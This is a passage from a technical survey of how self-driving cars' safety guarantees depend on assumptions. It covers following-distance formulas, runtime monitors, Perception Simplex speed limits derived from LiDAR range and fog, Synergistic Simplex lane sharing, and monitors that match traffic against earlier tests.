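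Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined the rule for following another car. The minimum gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if that is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it can count on, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. The first three terms are how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is how far the front car travels.

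Koopman and colleagues first found that the formula misses some collisions, because it compares only where the two cars end up, and they can collide before either has stopped. Suppose, ignoring response time, that the front car is travelling at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while the rear car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 8. Both need 25 metres to stop, so the formula allows a gap of zero. But the rear car gains 8.3 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so they will crash if the gap is any smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases.

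The values of b and B are a harder problem. Braking depends on friction and on how hard the car presses on the road, which depends on the slope. Downhill, gravity also pulls against the brakes, and on a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn. For the car on ice at 70 mph, a 5% downhill slope cancels about half the available braking and doubles the stopping distance to about a kilometre. On a downhill slope of 10% or more, the car can't stop.

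Conditions can also change after the check. Koopman and colleagues list a road that suddenly ices over, brakes that fade as they overheat, a puddle that wets a brake disc, and a boulder that stops the front car faster than its brakes could. In their most extreme example, a car follows another into a steep, icy valley, leaving a large gap and obeying the rule. The front car slides through the bottom and up the other side, then back down into the car behind.

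If a designer used worst-case values to cover all of this, the car would leave gaps on a dry summer motorway that other drivers would hardly tolerate. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 metres per second (56 mph), with a front car that might brake at up to 1 g, or 9.8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs a gap of about 40 metres if it can count on braking at 0.6 g, but 695 metres if it can count on only 0.05 g, as on ice.

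Their answer is to divide the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", such as flat dry pavement or icy hills, and prove a safe gap for each. Each proof can be exact, but it remains uncertain whether the car has selected the right micro-ODD. They admit that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it puts the uncertainty in a more manageable form. That seems right for variation the car can detect. For example, a car that detects near-freezing temperatures can switch to cautious values before it reaches a bridge, where ice tends to form first.

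Black ice that the car doesn't detect still causes a silent failure, because the car relies on a proof that assumes dry pavement. Koopman and colleagues say that separate micro-ODDs are useful only when the car can observe or estimate the difference between them, which agrees with the limit that Wan and colleagues later proved. The software that makes the selection also becomes part of the trusted base, so if it relies on a weather service, the car's safety depends on that service too.

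### Evidence for each assumption

The natural extension of certified control is to require evidence for the assumptions as well. A certificate for driving at 70 mph would have to contain signed readings showing that the road has enough grip, and the monitor would reject any certificate without them. This is probably the right approach and would turn some silent failures into refusals, but providing the evidence can be difficult, as it is for grip.

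Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could brake occasionally to check that its brakes still work as expected. The same test could measure grip, but light braking gives only a lower bound. Braking at 0.2 g shows that the friction coefficient is at least 0.2, which means a braking distance of up to 250 metres at 70 mph. To show that the coefficient is at least 0.67, the value implied by the Highway Code's braking distance, the car would have to brake almost as hard as in an emergency. It could instead estimate the limit from how much the tyres slip under light braking, but the monitor would then rely on a model of the tyres.

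Any such test also measures the road under the car, while the certificate covers the road ahead, so a monitor that uses the test to check the certificate depends on the assumption that the two are alike. A thermometer could support that assumption by ruling out ice on a warm day, but it could not rule out spilled oil, and using it requires assuming that it works. Each piece of evidence replaces one assumption with another, so some assumption always remains untested.

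Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give a formula that shows why. Let m be a model of the system, x the data used to design it, w the real system and e its surroundings. Then

(the guarantee holds for m and x) ∧ (the assumptions hold for w, e, m and x) ⇒ (the guarantee holds for w in e)

A proof can establish the first part, but the second part is about the real world, so another proof can only replace it with different real-world assumptions.

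Extra evidence is worth adding when the assumption it introduces is easier to test than the old one, or less likely to fail at the same time. For example, a technician can check in a garage that a thermometer is accurate to two degrees, but not that the next 96 metres of road have normal grip. A designer can reasonably stop adding evidence once the remaining assumptions can be checked in this way, and the safety case should then list them.

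Researchers often don't list the assumptions their certificates depend on. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. They gave these assumptions 637 tags, of which 54% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. They conclude that many analyses rely on accurate sensing without mentioning it. Jackson and colleagues do better, because they name the sensors as part of the trusted base and discuss what their certificates miss.

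### Watching for broken assumptions

Another approach is to let the car drive while a second monitor checks for signs that an assumption has failed. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, starts with a proof that every behaviour of a mathematical model is safe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex is needed because the proof covers a real machine only as far as the model describes it adequately.

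ModelPlex derives a runtime check from the model and proves the check correct. The check tests whether the model allows the change from one measured state to the next. If the model allows the change, and the first state met the proof's starting conditions, the second state is also safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies RSS rules, describes this as the new state inheriting the safety proof.

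Suppose the model assumes that full braking decelerates the car at 6.5 metres per second squared or more. From 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, a car that brakes fully for a tenth of a second should slow to 30.6 or less. On ice it slows only to 31.2, so the check fails almost at once.

But the check can fail only after the car has started to brake. At a steady speed on a straight road, the car moves in almost the same way on ice as on dry tarmac, so its measurements fit the model either way. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to uncertain measurements, shows that the monitor detects a violation as soon as the violation has a physical effect. A fallback that acts immediately could then recover, as long as the model still describes what the fallback does. But the fallback here is braking, which does not work on ice as the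 model assumes.

### How much confidence to have

Many assumptions can't be settled with a yes or no. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each one holds. Their method has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, joined by a logical formula such as "A and B".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that assumptions it rates at 80% hold about 80% of the time.
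3. Combine the ratings according to the formula. For "A and B", the simplest way is to multiply them.

Two monitors and their product were tested on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Each was scored on how well it separated safe runs from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the hill, the individual monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and their product scored 0.78. Combining them helped less underwater, where they scored 0.80 and 0.66 and their product scored 0.82. The product's confidence still differed from the actual rate of safe runs by an average of 13 percentage points on the hill and 11 underwater. That error may be small enough for deciding when to slow down, but it is far too large to support a claim about one death in 100 million miles.

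Multiplying the assumptions' probabilities also treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues call this conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But when all the assumptions must hold, a shared cause seems to make the product more conservative, because the failures then tend to coincide. If two assumptions each hold 95% of the time, the product is about 90%, but if they always fail together, both hold 95% of the time. Assuming independence is dangerous for backups, where only one of the two has to hold. Two independent sensors that each work 95% of the time give 99.75%, but if they always fail together, for example in snowstorms, the true figure is 95%.

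Calibration also requires examples in which the assumption failed. To calibrate a monitor for grip, a developer needs drives on roads with known amounts of ice. The result applies only if later roads resemble those, which is another assumption about the real world.

### Betting against the model

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, October 2026) addresses how much evidence a monitor should collect before it raises an alarm. It treats the monitor as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the model, on terms that give no expected profit if the model is right. If the gambler makes a large profit anyway, the model is probably wrong. Raising the alarm when the gambler has 20 units keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the run.

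In one example, a simulated agent tries to step right, and under the model its chance of success is between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, since even at 85% it returns an average of 0.995 times the stake. If wind raises the real chance to 95%, the stake grows by about 4.6% a step in the long run and takes around 67 steps to reach 20 times its starting value. At 20 steps a second, a car at 70 mph would cover about 100 metres in that time. A larger mismatch would be detected sooner, and better bets would shorten the delay slightly.

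Kurečka and colleagues show that an earlier kind of betting-based monitor, which reduces each observation to a single score, can miss a systematic error if the error doesn't affect the score. Their own design can use extra information, such as the agent's location. In 925 tests across 23 simulated environments, this information greatly reduced the number of undetected errors.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to barrier certificates, the design-time proofs mentioned earlier. A barrier function gives each state a number, with 1 or more for every unsafe state, and the proof requires that the number not rise on average as the system runs. The monitor bets that the number will rise. In a test on a robot policy that uses vision and language, an alarm triggered a preset intervention, which reduced the number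 of unsafe runs. The monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict that the system is about to become unsafe.

Both methods limit false alarms, but missed alarms matter more for silent failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the 5% limit. Kurečka and colleagues prove that their monitor gathers evidence about as fast, in the long run, as the best monitor of its type, but this doesn't help if the observations contain no evidence. At a steady 70 mph on black ice, a monitor that measures only the car's motion gets almost no evidence of the ice.

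These monitors let the car continue unless they raise an alarm, as automatic emergency braking does. Certified control is attractive because it instead stops the car when a certificate is missing. The monitors are still worth adding because they can catch errors in a model that nobody thought to require evidence for. But the absence of alarms does not prove that the road has grip, because a monitor can miss a slippery road.

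## Limits computed from sensor range, weather and speed

A designer can prevent some silent failures by writing down the validity domain and calculating as much of it as possible before the car drives. Perception Simplex, a design from the University of Illinois and partner universities, does this only for obstacles that the driving software fails to detect. It calculates a top speed from the LiDAR unit's range and spacing, the weather and the brakes. Below that speed, the car can stop for any stationary obstacle above a set height, as long as a few listed constraints hold.

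### A monitor that does its own sensing

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) divides the car's software into two layers. The mission layer, which in the paper's tests is Baidu's open-source Apollo 5.0, drives the car. The safety layer runs a simple geometric algorithm on the LiDAR data and compares the obstacles it finds with the mission layer's list. If the list lacks an obstacle that the car might hit before it can stop, the safety layer brakes. It also enforces the speed limit.

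The choice of danger is based on crash reports. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the software either failed to detect something in the car's path (two lorries and a crash barrier) or ignored it (a pedestrian).

Jackson and colleagues gave up on this kind of monitor because they considered it too complicated to verify. Bansal and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring much less of the monitor. Their safety layer needs only the distance to an obstacle's nearest edge, within a known error, and the stretch of road that the obstacle blocks. It doesn't have to identify the obstacle, because the car stays out of all occupied space, whatever occupies it.

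The resulting guarantee is narrow. If a deer jumps into the road and the mission layer fails to detect it, the safety layer brakes. Once the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting the deer might be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot determine which is better.

Perception Simplex also has the opposite default to certified control. If echoes are missing, its safety layer finds no obstacle and the car carries on. If fog blocked the echo from a stopped lorry, certified control would therefore issue a refusal, while Perception Simplex would fail without warning. The written constraints are much more important for Perception Simplex because nothing else protects the car when the sensor returns too little.

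### When the algorithm finds an obstacle

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) works out when the Depth Clustering algorithm succeeds. LiDAR readings form vertical columns, with one reading from each row of the sensor. The algorithm takes the lowest reading in a column to be on the road and works upwards, calculating the slope from each reading to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. Where the slope changes by more than a threshold, set at 10 degrees, the algorithm marks that reading and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

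If at least two rows hit an upright obstacle, the algorithm always finds it. Let α be the slope from the last road reading to the first reading on the obstacle. The slope from that reading to the next one up is 90 degrees, because the obstacle's face is vertical. The two changes in slope are then α and 90 − α, so one of them must be at least 45 degrees, far above the threshold.

If only one row hits the obstacle, α alone has to exceed 10 degrees, and whether it does depends on how far in front of the obstacle the last road reading fell. For a hit 30 cm above the road, a road reading one metre in front gives a slope of 17 degrees, and the algorithm detects the obstacle. A road reading three metres in front gives a slope of only 6 degrees, and the algorithm treats the obstacle as road.

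The smallest height that the algorithm is sure to find therefore rises and falls with distance as different rows come into play. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line that never drops below this jagged curve, which gives a simple rule they call a detectability model. The algorithm finds an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. They also work out versions for sloping obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, hills and small errors in measured distance. For the 64-row sensor behind Waymo's public dataset, the exact curve stays below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres.

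### Three constraints

The model holds only under three constraints:

- C1: every LiDAR pulse that meets something solid within range, including the road, produces a recorded echo from the first thing it meets.
- C2: the obstacle is wide enough for at least one column of readings to hit it.
- C3: at least one reading falls on the road in front of the obstacle.

C2 quantifies the thin-pole problem. The minimum width is the distance multiplied by the angle between sensor columns, in radians. Waymo's sensor has a column every 0.136 degrees, so the minimum is about 18 cm at 75 metres. The simulated sensor that Bansal and colleagues use for their speed calculation has a column every degree, so the minimum is 37 cm at 21 metres, which could be wider than a person standing sideways.

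C3 rules out obstacles very close to the car. The lowest row of the simulated sensor reaches the road 3.9 metres away, and that of Waymo's roof sensor 6.7 metres away. Anything nearer, such as the next car in a queue at traffic lights, can leave the algorithm with no road reading to start from. Bansal and colleagues suggest covering this area with extra sensors mounted lower on the car.

C1 is by far the strongest of the three. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that dust, smoke, fog, rain and extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can violate it. They describe C2 and C3 as easy to mitigate, but C1 as an inherent limitation of LiDAR that they can't mitigate directly.

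Bansal and colleagues state that, once a regulator has set the minimum height of obstacle that cars must avoid, the constraints and the safe speed together determine the system's "operational design domain". This is closer to V, the validity domain, than to D, the declared conditions, because it describes where the guarantee holds, and a developer could still declare something wider. The list of constraints does not fully describe V, because the guarantee also depends on fresh data arriving without loss and on brakes that achieve the assumed deceleration. Bansal and colleagues state these conditions elsewhere in the paper.

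### From range to speed

Suppose the safety layer detects an obstacle as soon as it comes within a usable distance D. The car continues at speed v for the latency L, the time the computers take to respond, and then brakes at a constant deceleration a. It stops just in time if

D = vL + v²/(2a)

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives a quadratic equation in v:

v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0

Its positive solution is the safe speed:

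v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The final aL in the paper's formula belongs outside the square root, but is easy to misread as being inside it. The mistake hardly matters for a fast computer but is dangerous for a slow one. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a usable distance of 21 metres and a latency of half a second, the maximum safe speed is 14.4 metres per second. The misread formula gives about 18, which is faster than the car could safely go even with no latency.

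D is the shorter of two ranges, minus a safety margin. One is the maximum range at which the LiDAR still receives echoes in the current weather. The other is the maximum range at which the detectability model guarantees detection of the shortest obstacle the car has to avoid.

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues assume a LiDAR range of 100 metres, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a latency of 0.01 seconds, a margin of 0.1 metres and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, the height of a saloon car's back end. They get a safe speed of 17.71 metres per second, or about 40 mph. At that speed, the stopping equation gives 0.18 metres for latency and 20.91 metres for braking, so D is about 21 metres.

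The sensor has a nominal range of 100 metres, but the guarantee uses only about a fifth of it because the gaps between the sensor's rows widen with distance. If the 32 rows are evenly spaced, they are about 1.3 degrees apart, which is half a metre at a distance of 21 metres and 2.3 metres at 100 metres. An obstacle 0.75 metres tall could therefore fit between two rows well within the nominal range. Lower obstacles, such as a tyre lying in the road, have a shorter guaranteed range and would require a lower speed.

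Since the limit is a formula, a developer can calculate what each assumption is worth. The table changes one part of the example at a time:

| Assumption | Safe speed |
|---|---|
| As published | 17.7 m/s (40 mph) |
| Latency of 0.048 s, the worst that the safety layer's two stages reached in tests | 17.4 m/s (39 mph) |
| The same latency plus 0.1 s waiting for the next LiDAR scan | 16.7 m/s (37 mph) |
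| Deceleration of 0.1 g, as on ice | 6.4 m/s (14 mph) |
| Usable range of 75 m, as on Waymo's 64-row sensor | 33.4 m/s (75 mph) |

The published latency of 0.01 seconds is close to the safety layer's average of about 0.008 seconds. But a guarantee must be based on the worst case, and the measured times don't include waiting for data. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes another recent design in which the LiDAR unit is the bottleneck, typically at 10 scans a second. The mistake is minor for the car considered here, because correcting the latency lowers its speed limit by only about 1 metre per second.

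Grip matters much more. On black ice, a car travelling at the published limit needs about 160 metres to stop. The formula gives the right limit only if the car can detect the ice.

### Haze and fog

Particles in the air scatter and absorb laser light. By the Beer–Lambert law, the share of a pulse's power that survives a distance R is e^(−σR), where σ is the attenuation coefficient of the air. Bansal and colleagues reason that a sensor needs the same minimum share in any weather, so σR must be the same at the edge of its range on a clear day and a foggy one. This gives a rule of thumb:

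range now = (σ in clear air / σ now) × range in clear air

The paper uses typical coefficients of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog. Haze cuts a range of 100 metres to 10. Subtracting the 0.1-metre margin leaves a usable distance of 9.9 metres, and the safe speed falls from 17.7 to about 12.1 metres per second (27 mph).

Dense fog cuts the sensor's range to 1 metre. The speed formula still gives 3.6 metres per second (8 mph), but this result is invalid because the sensor's lowest row doesn't reach the road until 3.9 metres. With no road readings, C3 fails and the guarantee covers no speed. Software that calculated the speed without checking the constraints would let the car drive at 8 mph with no working obstacle detection.

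These ranges are rough because the rule leaves out something more important than haze. An echo also weakens as it spreads out. In the standard model that Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, use to add fog to clear-weather LiDAR recordings, the power received from an object at distance R is proportional to

e^(−2αR) / R²

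where α is the attenuation coefficient and the 2 accounts for the journey out and back. The coefficients in Perception Simplex have no stated units, but they make sense only per kilometre. At 0.1 per kilometre, 100 metres of clear air removes just 1% of the light, so absorption can't be what limits the sensor to 100 metres on a clear day. Spreading is the main limit, and fog doesn't change it.

The table compares the rule of thumb with the range at which Hahner and colleagues' formula gives the same received power as at 100 metres in clear air. The coefficient in the last row comes from *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset that equates 0.06 per metre with a visibility of 50 metres.

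| Air | Attenuation per km | Range by rule of thumb | Range with spreading included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 | 100 m | 100 m |
| Haze | 1 | 10 m | 92 m |
| Fog | 10 | 1 m | 57 m |
| Fog with 50 m visibility | 60 | 0.2 m | 24 m |

On these figures, even the thickest fog in the table wouldn't lower the simulated car's speed limit, which already assumes a usable range of only 21 metres. The rule of thumb is so cautious that a car using it would crawl or stop in weather its sensor could handle. Measurements also suggest that moderate weather reduces range by less than a factor of ten. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites tests by Kutila and colleagues in which fog and snowfall reduced detection distance by 25%, though they had no accurate record of how thick the fog or snow was.

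But the larger ranges would be unsafe to use as they stand, partly because a lidar's range depends on how much light the obstacle reflects. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) lists two ranges for the Velodyne units tested, 120 metres for a surface that reflects 80% of the light and 50 metres for one that reflects 10%. If the starting range is 50 metres, fog with 50-metre visibility reduces it to about 17.5 metres, which does lower the speed limit, to about 16 metres per second. To satisfy C1, a developer has to use the range for the darkest obstacle the car must avoid, such as a pedestrian in a black coat.

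Bijelic and colleagues tested four LiDAR units in a fog chamber in France, where a person carried reflective panels away from the sensors. When visibility was below 40 metres, the sensors lost even a panel that reflected 90% of the light at well under 25 metres. A calculation that includes spreading gives 21 metres at 40-metre visibility, which fits these measurements far better than the rule of thumb does. The panels were wet, which can strengthen the reflection, so a dry object might be lost at a shorter distance. These are older sensors, and newer ones may do better.

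The other reason is that fog produces its own echoes. Hahner and colleagues show that in thick enough fog, the echo from droplets near the car can be stronger than the echo from a solid object 30 metres away. The sensor reports the distance to the droplets, and the object is missing from the data. The car brakes unnecessarily if the safety layer treats the droplets as an obstacle, but if a filter removes them, the data contain no sign of the object. A false echo in the lowest row could cause another problem, because the algorithm assumes that this reading is on the road and compares all the readings above with it.

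### Estimating the range while driving

Bansal and colleagues leave it to other researchers to measure the LiDAR range in the current weather. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, proposes a method that uses the fog's own echoes. It works as follows:

1. A neural network separates fog echoes from echoes off solid objects.
2. The software keeps the fog echoes between 0.5 and 3 metres from the sensor and plots the logarithm of their strength against distance.
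3. The points should lie near a straight line with a slope of −2β, where β is the attenuation coefficient, so the slope gives β.
4. The range estimate is 3.912/β, the standard formula for how far a person can make out an object in fog.

On two recordings of heavy fog, the method gave a β of 0.21 to 0.22 per metre and a range of about 17 to 19 metres. Processing each scan took 60 to 70 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card in the car. Over six fog runs, estimates of the distance at which the LiDAR first detected an object were off by 1.99 metres on average. Those estimates came from a regression that Lee fitted to the runs, so the error doesn't show that the simple formula is equally accurate.

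An error of two metres is 20 times Perception Simplex's margin of 0.1 metres. If the car drives at its limit and the true range is two metres shorter than the estimate, it reaches the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second (12 mph). A developer could subtract a larger margin, but would need to know the worst error, not just the average.

Lee suggests using the estimate to cap speed and to check whether the car is within its ODD. The estimate would also fit Perception Simplex well, but the neural network that labels the fog echoes would then become part of the trusted base. The method also smooths β over five scans on either side of the current one. At 14 scans a second, a car would have to wait about a third of a second for the later scans or use only past ones. Either would delay its response as it drove into a fog bank.

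### Recordings and simulations

Bansal and colleagues tested the obstacle detector on 16 scenes chosen at random from the clear-weather part of Waymo's dataset. The scenes contain 98,224 labelled obstacles. The researchers removed 5,194 that were nearer than the first road reading, as C3 requires, and then those the car had no risk of hitting, leaving 7,565.

The detector found 7,402 of these by the automatic criteria. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had not missed any of them. In 153 cases the label was misplaced or larger than the real obstacle, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two pieces.

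Zero misses in 7,565 independent trials would support a miss rate below about one in 2,500 with 95% confidence, by the same formula that gives 3/F for test miles. These trials aren't independent, because the same vehicle can appear in consecutive frames, as it did in all ten cases of splitting. The inspectors had also designed the test, and nobody appears to have checked the 7,402 successes in the same way. The result is still useful for the parts of the algorithm that the proof doesn't cover. The detectability model describes only how the algorithm separates obstacles from road. The full program also groups points into objects and filters out noise, and either step could lose an obstacle.

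The safety margin is smaller than the distance error the test allowed. The test counted an obstacle as found even if the detector overestimated its distance by up to 10 cm plus 5%. At 21 metres that is about 1.2 metres, but the speed calculation allows for only 0.1 metres. With the largest permitted error, a car driving at the calculated speed limit would hit the obstacle at about 4 metres per second (9 mph). Increasing the margin to 1.2 metres fixes this and lowers the safe speed only to 17.3 metres per second.

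To test the whole system, Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached another vehicle in its path. They ran ten simulations for each combination of eight starting speeds (5 to 40 metres per second), ten starting distances (10 to 100 metres) and three set-ups. In the first set-up, the mission layer controlled the car alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which gives the best result braking can achieve. In the third, they deleted the obstacle from the mission layer's output, so only the safety layer could prevent a crash.

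Below 17.71 metres per second, the safety layer did as well as immediate braking. Above that speed it had more collisions, as the theory allows. This supports the formula well, but over a narrow range of conditions. Only three of the eight speeds are below the limit, so 300 of the 2,400 runs test the guarantee directly, all with the same kind of obstacle. The evidence envelope, E, contains clear weather and stationary cars. No experiment in the paper tested the calculated limits for haze and fog.

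### Taking the lane from a neural network

Perception Simplex can stop a car unnecessarily because its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are. A vehicle parked beside the lane may be close enough to count as a collision risk, even though the car would pass it safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the two layers exchange information.

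The safety layer sends the mission layer the constraint it has violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and otherwise brakes. The safety layer also receives lane boundaries from the mission layer's neural network. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

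The paper proves that the exchange of plans always ends in a safe action. One of the theorem's assumptions, titled "Validity Domain", requires the safety software to operate within its stated constraints, so that its checks are correct and a safe action always exists. Given this assumption, the proof is short. The car can follow the original plan, the revised plan or the fallback. It can follow either plan only if that plan has passed a check, which is assumed to be correct, and the fallback is assumed to be safe. The theorem therefore establishes that replanning adds no danger inside the validity domain, but the algorithm does not test whether the car is inside it.

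The assumptions that the sensors never fail and that all obstacles are stationary reduce that domain considerably further. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, and so applies to motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. Their argument holds for a lorry ahead in the same lane, since the worst it can do is stop instantly. But the guarantee doesn't cover a car that cuts in from the next lane, which is common on motorways, or a pedestrian who steps off the kerb.

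They tested the lane information in CARLA, the simulator that Guajardo and colleagues used, with ten runs for each design in each scenario. When a missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the neural network alone crashed every time. Both Simplex designs stopped every time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, nothing crashed, but the share of runs in which the car completed its route differed greatly:

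| Design | Routes completed beside a near-lane obstacle | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 1.0 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0.1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.7 | 15.1 s |

Perception Simplex stopped for a harmless obstacle in nine of ten runs. Jackson and colleagues expected this kind of needless braking from a simple monitor. Synergistic Simplex stopped needlessly in three of ten runs, but ten runs of one scenario can't show how often either design would do so in ordinary traffic.

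The neural network in CARLA couldn't accept outside constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with a missed obstacle in its lane, succeeding when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the braking zone. No test combined the two directions of communication.

### What a wrong lane costs

The safety layer now relies on lane detection, so its guarantee depends on a learned component being correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that this doesn't weaken the guarantee. A car with wrong lane boundaries may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does, so the car already needs correct lane detection, just as it needs working brakes. The original guarantee covered only cases where obstacle detection is the sole fault, and in those cases lane detection is correct.

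The argument holds for the guarantee as defined, but Perception Simplex also protects the car in some cases the guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose the network misses a stopped lorry and places the lane two metres too far to the left. Perception Simplex brakes because it doesn't use the lane position, but Synergistic Simplex may place the lorry in the neighbouring lane and only release the throttle.

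The paper's own formulas show the difference. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault by itself makes the car's plan unsafe, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If both faults occur, the chance of an unsafe plan is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the neural network alone
- f₁ for Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex

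With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are 92%, 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk "marginally higher", which is true only if f₃ is small or the two faults rarely coincide.

A rule meant to keep one fault from misleading both layers lets the safety layer use an output of the mission layer only if that output neither feeds into obstacle detection nor depends on it. Using an earlier stage that feeds obstacle detection would provably break the guarantee, because a fault in that stage could mislead both layers. But the rule permits a lane detector that shares an earlier stage with the obstacle detector, and a fault in that stage can still reach the safety layer through the lane boundaries. In the CARLA tests, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare on the camera could plausibly hide a white lorry and a white lane line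 at the same time.

Adding the lane information lets the car continue in more situations but shrinks V, as a looser density check does in certified control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a stricter design in which the monitor and backup controller use only LiDAR and reduce each scan to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45 degrees to the left and right. This avoids relying on learned components, but three distances aren't enough to tell which lane an obstacle is in.

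Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends mostly on f₃. Bansal and colleagues didn't measure f₃ because they assumed the lane boundaries were correct in every test. Repeating the in-lane test with the boundaries shifted by a metre or two would show how often the car releases the throttle when it needs to brake.

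## Detecting departure from the envelope directly

A speed limit for fog protects a car only if something on board measures the fog. Certified control doesn't measure the conditions. It intervenes when the generator can't produce an acceptable certificate, which means the car has left C, the certifiable set. The alternative is to compare the current situation with D, the declared ODD, or E, the evidence envelope, and intervene when the car leaves it. A car usually can't compare its situation with V, the validity domain, because V depends on facts such as the grip of the road ahead.

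Researchers have built direct monitors from test records, written ODDs, training data and conditional safety arguments. Most of these monitors need a description of the surroundings, so the safety case may again depend on perception software.

### Matching traffic against earlier tests

Jackson and colleagues call certified control "similar" to the monitor by Mauritz, Howar and Rausch that warns when a car meets a situation its tests did not cover. *Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles through Seamless Integration of System Development* (Mauritz, 2019) describes a full version, built for the lane-change assistant of a prototype highway pilot. The monitor simplifies the assistant's own description of nearby vehicles and lanes. For example, it records whether another vehicle's relative speed is above or below a limit, and drops absolute speeds. When the assistant passes a simulated test,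 the monitor stores the simplified situations from that test. On the road, a situation counts as tested only if its simplified form matches a stored one.

By default, neither design lets the car continue without a match in one case or a certificate in the other. A match is weaker evidence than a certificate because it shows only that the assistant once behaved correctly in a situation with the same simplified description, where the car was perhaps travelling at half the speed.

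The first library came from 24 test cases, less than 15 minutes of simulated driving in total. By the monitor's judgement the assistant passed 16 of them, which supplied 77 different situations. Mauritz then compared this library with simulated random traffic and with recordings from two German motorways:

| Driving | Length | Situations already tested | Situations where the assistant broke a requirement |
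|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulations with random traffic | about 10½ min each | 12–17% | 0–2.2% |
| A39 motorway | 6 min 34 s | 1.57% | 1.98% |
| A2 motorway | 5 min 53 s | 0.68% | 2.70% |

On the A2, the library covered the equivalent of about 2.4 seconds of a six-minute drive. An alarm that sounded in every untested situation would have been on for more than 99% of the drive, and about 97% of those alarms would have come while the assistant was behaving correctly.

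Mauritz based seven more tests on the A2 recording. These enlarged the library to 369 situations and raised its match with the A2 to 10.37%. Even this figure is inflated, because Mauritz evaluated the tests on the recording they came from, and the library now included situations from three tests that the assistant had failed.

The assistant never broke a requirement in a situation that the first library marked as tested. In one of the simulations, about 2,900 situations matched the library, and at that run's overall error rate about 63 of them would have contained errors. The absence of any is fairly good evidence that the simplification kept the details that mattered. The motorway recordings provide much weaker evidence, because at their error rates we would expect only about four errors in the tested situations.

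The library also depends on the verdicts used to build it. Engineers judged the same 24 tests by eye and failed two, while the monitor failed eight others. Five of the monitor's failures came from missing data about slip roads or a disagreement about unknown lane markings, rather than from bad lane changes. Situations from both tests that the engineers failed went into the library as successes.

This kind of monitor gives no advance warning, and it depends on accurate output from the perception software. If that software misses a stopped lorry, the monitor compares an apparently empty lane with its library and may well find a match.

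### Broader entries and a better use

One way to reduce the alarms is to store general descriptions instead of exact situations. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, use a catalogue of logical formulas written by experts. If σ is the current situation and S₁, …, Sₘ are the entries, the rule is:

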